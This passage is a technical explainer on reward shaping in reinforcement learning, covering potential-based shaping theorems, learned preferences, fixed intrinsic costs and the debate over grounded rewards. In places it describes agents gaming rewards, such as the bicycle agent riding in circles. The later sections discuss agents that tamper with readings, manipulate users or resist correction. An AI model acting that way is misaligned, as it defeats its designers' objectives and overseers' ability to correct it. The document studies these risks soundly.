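A designer can often score the final outcome, but an agent may rarely reach a score that comes only at the end. A learned reward could guide it in the meantime, but adding that reward to the designer's score can lead the agent away from the designer's objective. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

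Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a safe way to add guidance is potential shaping, the kind of change that EPIC ignores. The designer picks a bounded function Φ, the potential, and adds this term to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added term exactly when it is optimal without it. To prove this, add up the discounted terms over T moves:

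[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies that start in s₀ therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other kind of transition bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the original reward.

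A world with three states shows the difference. The agent starts in A and can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the Frisbee, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from A to B, and another uses potentials of 1 for A, 5 for B and 0 for the Frisbee.

| Plan | Intended return | With the bonus | With the potentials |
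|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to the Frisbee | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −1 |

The bonus makes going back and forth the better plan. The potentials add 3.5 for moving from A to B, but subtract 4.1 for going back and 5 for the last move. Both returns are exactly 1, the potential of A, below the intended ones.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, here 9 for A and 10 for B. With this potential, each correct move has a shaped reward of 0 and the move back to A has one of −1.9, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A world model can help estimate such values. Ng and colleagues ran one test on a grid where each move worked 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and this sped up learning.

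The theorem also helps explain a result from Yu and Ye's work on learned distances. With γ = 1 and no task reward, the shaping terms for an imagined plan add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal, this sum ranks plans only by how close their last states are to the goal. Yu and Ye's planner did far better on the cube tasks when it scored plans this way than when it used a distance penalty at every step, which isn't potential-based.

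If an episode ends after a finite number of moves, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so the programmer has to give every final state the same potential, normally zero. Suppose instead that a hole-seeker's log-preferences serve as the potential and keep their learned values at the end. After n counts for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee, the leftover term raises the hole's return relative to the Frisbee's by 0.73 × ln n for three-move plans. The designer's rewards of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole put the Frisbee ahead by 6.48 after discounting, so the hole becomes the better plan once n passes about 7,250.

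With this method, the designer's reward alone determines which behaviour is optimal, so the learned reward can't break a tie between two outcomes that the designer's reward treats as equal. The theorem also doesn't cover how long training will take. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for basic Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting with Φ as the first guess of each state's value (reviewed in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A hole-seeker would start with a bad guess and fall in a number of times before correcting it.

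### When the potential is itself being learned

The proof assumes that Φ stays the same, but a reward learned from a world model changes during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. If Φₖ is the version of the potential at step k, the added term has to be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The agent then loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving, so the terms still cancel.

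An easy mistake is to use one version of the potential for both terms. Suppose the potential of B starts at 5 and drops by 1 with each visit, as a curiosity reward might. The agent receives 0.9 × 5 on arrival but loses only 4 when it leaves. Discounted to the time of the move into B, its net gain is 0.9 × (5 − 4) = 0.9, which gives it a reason to visit B that is unrelated to the task. With the correct pairing, it receives 0.9 × 4 on arrival, so its net gain is zero.

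Many agents learn repeatedly from stored transitions, which creates a similar problem if a programmer recomputes the rewards with the latest potential. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only the arrival term breaks the cancellation. Updating both terms is sound at any given moment, but the agent then learns from a series of different reward functions, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

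Bahrpeyma also notes that if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or memory, the extended theorem's guarantee applies only to a larger problem whose state includes them, and the original task may not keep the same optimal policies. Berseth and colleagues had to give their surprise-minimising agent its density as an input for the same reason. Almost every reward in the earlier sections depends on something the agent has learned, so a designer who wants the simple guarantee should freeze the learned reward before using it as a potential.

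### Learning a preference from demonstrations

Someone who can't write a reward may still be able to show what they want. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, fit the prior preference of an active inference agent to recordings of an expert. They first show that expected free energy behaves like a value function with its sign reversed. Its reward for one step is

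r = ln P*(o′) + [ln q(s′|o′) − ln p(s′|s, a)]

The reward has two parts. The first is the log-preference for the next observation. The second measures how much that observation changes the agent's belief about the new state from its earlier prediction, so it rewards informative observations. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the total.

Earlier active inference agents often preferred the same thing, the final goal, at every time step. This doesn't help an agent choose its first moves. On the lake, for example, the preference doesn't favor square 2 or square 4, because neither holds the Frisbee. Shin and colleagues instead let the preference depend on the current observation, so an agent can learn that an expert on square 1 goes to square 4 next. They report results comparable to those of traditional inverse reinforcement learning.

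A count gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. One move from square 1 can lead to squares 1, 2 or 4. If each starts with a count of one, a single demonstration through square 4 makes the agent prefer it to square 2 by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten demonstrations raise this to ln 11, or 2.40 nats. But if every demonstration goes down the left side of the lake, the agent learns nothing about square 3, so if it ends up there, it has no learned preference between going back and stepping into the hole on square 6. Like VIPER, the method also assumes that the expert was pursuing what the designer wants.

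### Learning a preference from successes and failures

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, need only a small set of demonstrations to begin with. After that, their agent learns its preference from whether each of its own attempts succeeded. The method has three steps:

1. After a successful episode, the agent gives the goal state a high positive weight and gives earlier states smaller ones, going backwards. After a failure, it does the same with negative weights, starting from the last state.
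2. It trains a preference model to imagine states similar to those with positive weights and unlike those with negative ones.
3. It trains its policy inside the world model. Part of the reward is the similarity between each predicted state and the state that the preference model imagines.

Suppose the weight halves with each step back, and the Frisbee is on square 8. In one episode the agent succeeds by going through squares 1, 4, 7 and 8, which get weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In another it fails by going through squares 1, 2, 3 and 6, which get −0.125, −0.25, −0.5 and −1. The weights for square 1 cancel, but square 4 is left with 0.25 and square 2 with −0.25. The two verdicts therefore give the agent a reason to go down rather than right, which no amount of experience with the lake's dynamics could have given it.

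Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on simulated control tasks, such as pressing a button behind a wall, where the agent sees only camera images and rarely receives a reward. They report that it learned faster and more stably than DreamerV3 and two earlier active inference agents, with higher total rewards and success rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference model, because R-AIF also differs from DreamerV3 in its exploration terms and in an extra term that refreshes the policy. R-AIF's planning score also includes the environment's reward, so the learned preference only supplements that reward.

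The exploration terms are unusual for active inference. R-AIF subtracts the expected information gain about its world model, to keep the agent in familiar states, and adds the entropy of the model's predictions. As written, this combination favours unpredictable places where the agent has nothing to learn, such as in front of a television showing static.

### Spreading a final reward over the steps

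The weights in R-AIF depend only on how close a state was to the end of the episode. Credit can be assigned more precisely by measuring how much each step changed the chance of success. Suppose an agent on the lake wanders at random with no time limit, and the Frisbee is on square 8. From the symmetry calculation in an earlier section, its chance of reaching the Frisbee before the hole is 0.5 on square 1, 0.6 on square 4 and 0.8 on square 7. The moves from square 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 8 therefore get credit of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The total, 0.5, is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.5 chance of success at the start. Each change is a potential difference, with the chance of success as the potential and γ = 1.

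Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, use this idea to train language models in text environments where the only reward is 1 for completing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. They build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in which a critic learns to estimate the chance of success from each state. Ordinary PPO uses the critic only on states the agent reaches. Their method, WM-PPO, also uses it on states the agent might have reached:

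1. The policy proposes several actions and carries out the first.
2. A world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted state.
4. Training makes the actions with better predicted results more likely, and also uses the average estimate to improve the critic.

The critic's judgements are unreliable when two actions have similar values. In a test on ALFWorld, the simulated household, it ranked 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps in value and 71% for the quarter with the largest. WM-PPO therefore tries alternative actions in some real episodes, records how often gaps of each size predicted the better outcome, and weights the comparisons accordingly.

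With a similar amount of real experience, WM-PPO completed 87.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for PPO. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of text-based science tasks, it completed 52.9%, compared with 39.3% for PPO. Gao and colleagues also compared this signal with the policy's agreement with itself. One round of training on the actions that the world model and critic preferred, with no task reward, raised a policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same training on the policy's own majority votes left it at 56.9%.

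That round did not use the task reward directly, but the critic had learned from it earlier. WM-PPO needs one verdict per attempt, and the critic still learns mainly from actual outcomes. The world model lets the agent apply the same verdicts to actions it never took, which gives the designer much more control per verdict, but it doesn't supply any values itself. The method also depends on what the world model can predict. Its predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

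### Selecting the reward rule by its results

A designer can also treat the agent's reward as a setting to be tuned. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this optimal reward framework in papers from 2009 and 2010. The designer has an outer objective, F, which scores an agent's whole history. The agent never sees F. It learns from an inner reward r, and the designer looks for the r whose agents score best on average:

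r* = the r that maximises E[F(history of an agent that learns from r)]

The average covers a range of possible worlds. In one experiment, an agent could open boxes that sometimes contained food, and F counted how often it ate. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best inner rewards still gave the agent reward for opening boxes from the start, so that it already had the skill when the food arrived. In another experiment, an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. F didn't include thirst, but the best inner reward was higher when the agent wasn't thirsty.

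Inner rewards can improve on F because real agents have limits. An agent with unlimited time to learn and plan could just maximise F, but one with a short life or planning horizon may do better with a reward that compensates for that limit.

In the lake example, the Frisbee is on square 8, and F is 1 if the agent reaches it. An agent that looks one move ahead and receives F as its reward has no reason to prefer any first move. If it instead receives an inner reward of 1 for being on square 4, 2 for square 7 and 3 for the Frisbee, with nothing after the episode ends, it goes from square 1 to 4 to 7 to 8 and collects the Frisbee every time.

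If the designer then upgrades the agent to look two moves ahead, it stops on square 7. Moving to the Frisbee at once is worth 3, while staying for one move and then taking the Frisbee is worth 5, so it stays. On the next move it faces the same choice and stays again. The inner reward served the outer objective only because the agent looked just one move ahead. It could also stop serving that objective if the world changed. If the Frisbee and the hole swapped places, the one-move planner would still go to square 7 and stay there, earning 2 per step, and never reach the Frisbee on square 6.

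The same numbers are safer when used as potentials. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for squares 1, 4 and 7, a real reward of 3 for the Frisbee, and γ = 0.9, the two-move planner gives going at once a value of 1 and waiting a value of 0.7.

### Evolved and meta-learned rewards

Evolution can select a learned reward that serves the designer's objective. *Evolving Self-Supervised Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) simulated 20 agents in a square world with 60 pieces of food and poison. Each agent had two neural networks. The action module chose its movements, and the reinforcement module received the same inputs and produced target outputs for the action module to imitate. Learning changed only the action module during an agent's life. Evolution shaped the reinforcement module by making agents that had eaten more food more likely to become parents.

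Le compared these agents with ones that only evolved and ones that only taught themselves, starting from random weights. He reports that, across four maps with 30 runs each, only the combination of evolution and self-teaching produced some intelligent behaviour. It makes sense that self-teaching alone failed, because a teacher with random weights has no connection to food.

Le describes the agents as learning without external supervision or reward. This is true within a lifetime, but each run of 100 generations used 2,000 lifetime scores, and Le chose what they measured. He describes the score in one place as the amount of food eaten and in another as energy, which falls when an agent eats poison. The difference matters because selection on food alone would put no direct pressure on agents to avoid poison.

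More recent methods train a single agent instead of breeding whole populations. In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh trained an inner reward by gradient descent. The agent updates its policy using the inner reward, and the program then adjusts that reward so that the updated policy would earn more of the task reward. A 2020 follow-up optimised the inner reward over whole lifetimes and showed that this reward could learn to encourage exploration. Bahrpeyma also reviews systems in which a language model writes the reward function as code and revises it based on the training results.

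Some methods add a learned term to the task reward, and others replace the task reward with a learned one. The potential-based theorem applies only to methods that add a term. A replacement has no such guarantee, so the designer has to rely on the outer score, which measures how agents behaved in the worlds and with the abilities they had during selection.

### Keeping part of the reward fixed

Yann LeCun proposed a more direct safeguard in a 2022 position paper on autonomous machine intelligence. His agent minimises a cost with two parts:

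C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, such as the equivalents of pain or hunger. Engineers write them, and learning can't change them. LeCun wants this so that the agent's behaviour can't drift towards bad goals. The TC terms belong to a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs from the agent's memories.

On the lake, the engineers might set the intrinsic cost at 4 for the hole, −4 for the Frisbee and 0 elsewhere. The critic would then learn a low cost for square 7 if the agent usually reaches the Frisbee from there. If the Frisbee and the hole swapped places, the critic's estimate for square 7 would be too low at first, but each fall would raise it because the hole's intrinsic cost is fixed. In the counting method, each fall instead strengthens the agent's preference for the hole.

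Like Kim and colleagues' self-prior, LeCun's design has fixed and learned parts, but its learned part predicts the fixed costs instead of adding its own preferences. The engineers need to write a formula for everything that must not drift, and they keep control over those things as long as three conditions hold.

The agent has to recognise the states that the formulas refer to. If a fixed formula is applied to a latent state, its meaning changes when retraining changes the encoder. The weights u and v also have to stay within bounds, because in LeCun's design another module, the configurator, adjusts them for each task, and a weight of zero would switch off a cost even though nobody can edit its formula. The formulas also have to be correct from the start, because the protections that stop the agent from changing them make errors harder to fix.

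### The dispute over grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton want the reward to stay adjustable. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions instead of from human judgements of those actions. The rewards would come from measurable signals in the world, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter. A neural network trained on the user's feedback would choose and combine these signals, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. People could correct the reward when they noticed signs of trouble.

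This resembles the optimal reward framework, with user satisfaction as the outer objective and the measurements as the inner reward.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. An agent that wants certain readings of heart rate and sleep doesn't necessarily care about the person. A capable enough agent could score higher by tampering with the readings or pressuring the user. Feedback has the same weakness, because an agent can get good ratings by deceiving or manipulating the people who give them. Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward, since a capable agent would foresee the correction and have a reason to prevent it.

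In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that judges the future by its current reward function may resist correction, while one that judges it by its later reward function has a reason to influence the feedback that sets that function. Silver and Sutton's proposal needs a way to avoid both problems, and user feedback doesn't provide one.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Gradual adjustment is a reasonable plan for an agent that can't predict or influence its users' corrections, and it requires much less foresight than LeCun's fixed costs. Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as agents become more capable, and learning from large amounts of experience is meant to make them more capable.

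### Whether active inference removes the need for reward design

Wen (2025) criticises Silver and Sutton for a different reason, arguing in *The Missing Reward* that someone would still have to design a reward for each of a user's goals, so the work would shift from collecting data to designing rewards. Wen proposes an active inference agent with a language model as its world model, and claims that such agents could "learn efficiently from experience while remaining aligned with human values".

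The paper has no experiments, but it works through an example. A laboratory assistant is preparing an enzyme test when an indicator turns yellow, which means that the solution is too acidic. The agent compares four options:

| Option | Information gain | Fit to preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then add base slowly | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Ask a person | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
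| Add base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Start again | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In Wen's formula, the lowest expected free energy belongs to the option with the highest sum, so the agent measures first. (The free energies printed in the paper are different numbers, but they put the options in the same order.)

Wen says that this happens without reward engineering, but somebody had to write the agent's five initial preferences and choose their weights, including 0.95 for keeping corrosive chemicals off the bench and the researcher, and 0.85 for finishing within 30 minutes. The 0.95 preference against spills is as explicit as the spill penalty that Wen says reinforcement learning would need.

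Sajid and colleagues make a similar argument with a thermostat. A reward for turning on the heating would be wrong in summer, and they say active inference avoids such problems by specifying preferred outcomes. Specifying a temperature is better than specifying an action, but a designer can do that with an ordinary reward function too. Wei shows in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that minimising expected free energy approximates what an ideal Bayesian reinforcement learner would do. The theory therefore helps an agent gather information well, but the agent will use that information to pursue whatever preferences it has.

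In this example, the agent's learning takes place in its world model. After the test, the assistant has raised its estimate of how often solutions turn acidic from 5% to 15% and refined its prediction of what the base does, but its five preferences haven't changed. If the agent stays aligned, it is because those preferences are fixed. The lake agent with hand-written preferences worked the same way when it recovered within an episode each time the Frisbee moved.

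So the claim is plausible for an agent with fixed preferences that somebody has specified correctly, but specifying those preferences is a form of reward design. For an agent that also learns its preferences from experience, the evidence is against the claim, since Pepper's agents came to prefer grey walls. Wen acknowledges that agents that form their own objectives raise concerns about alignment and recommends deploying them in stages with careful monitoring.
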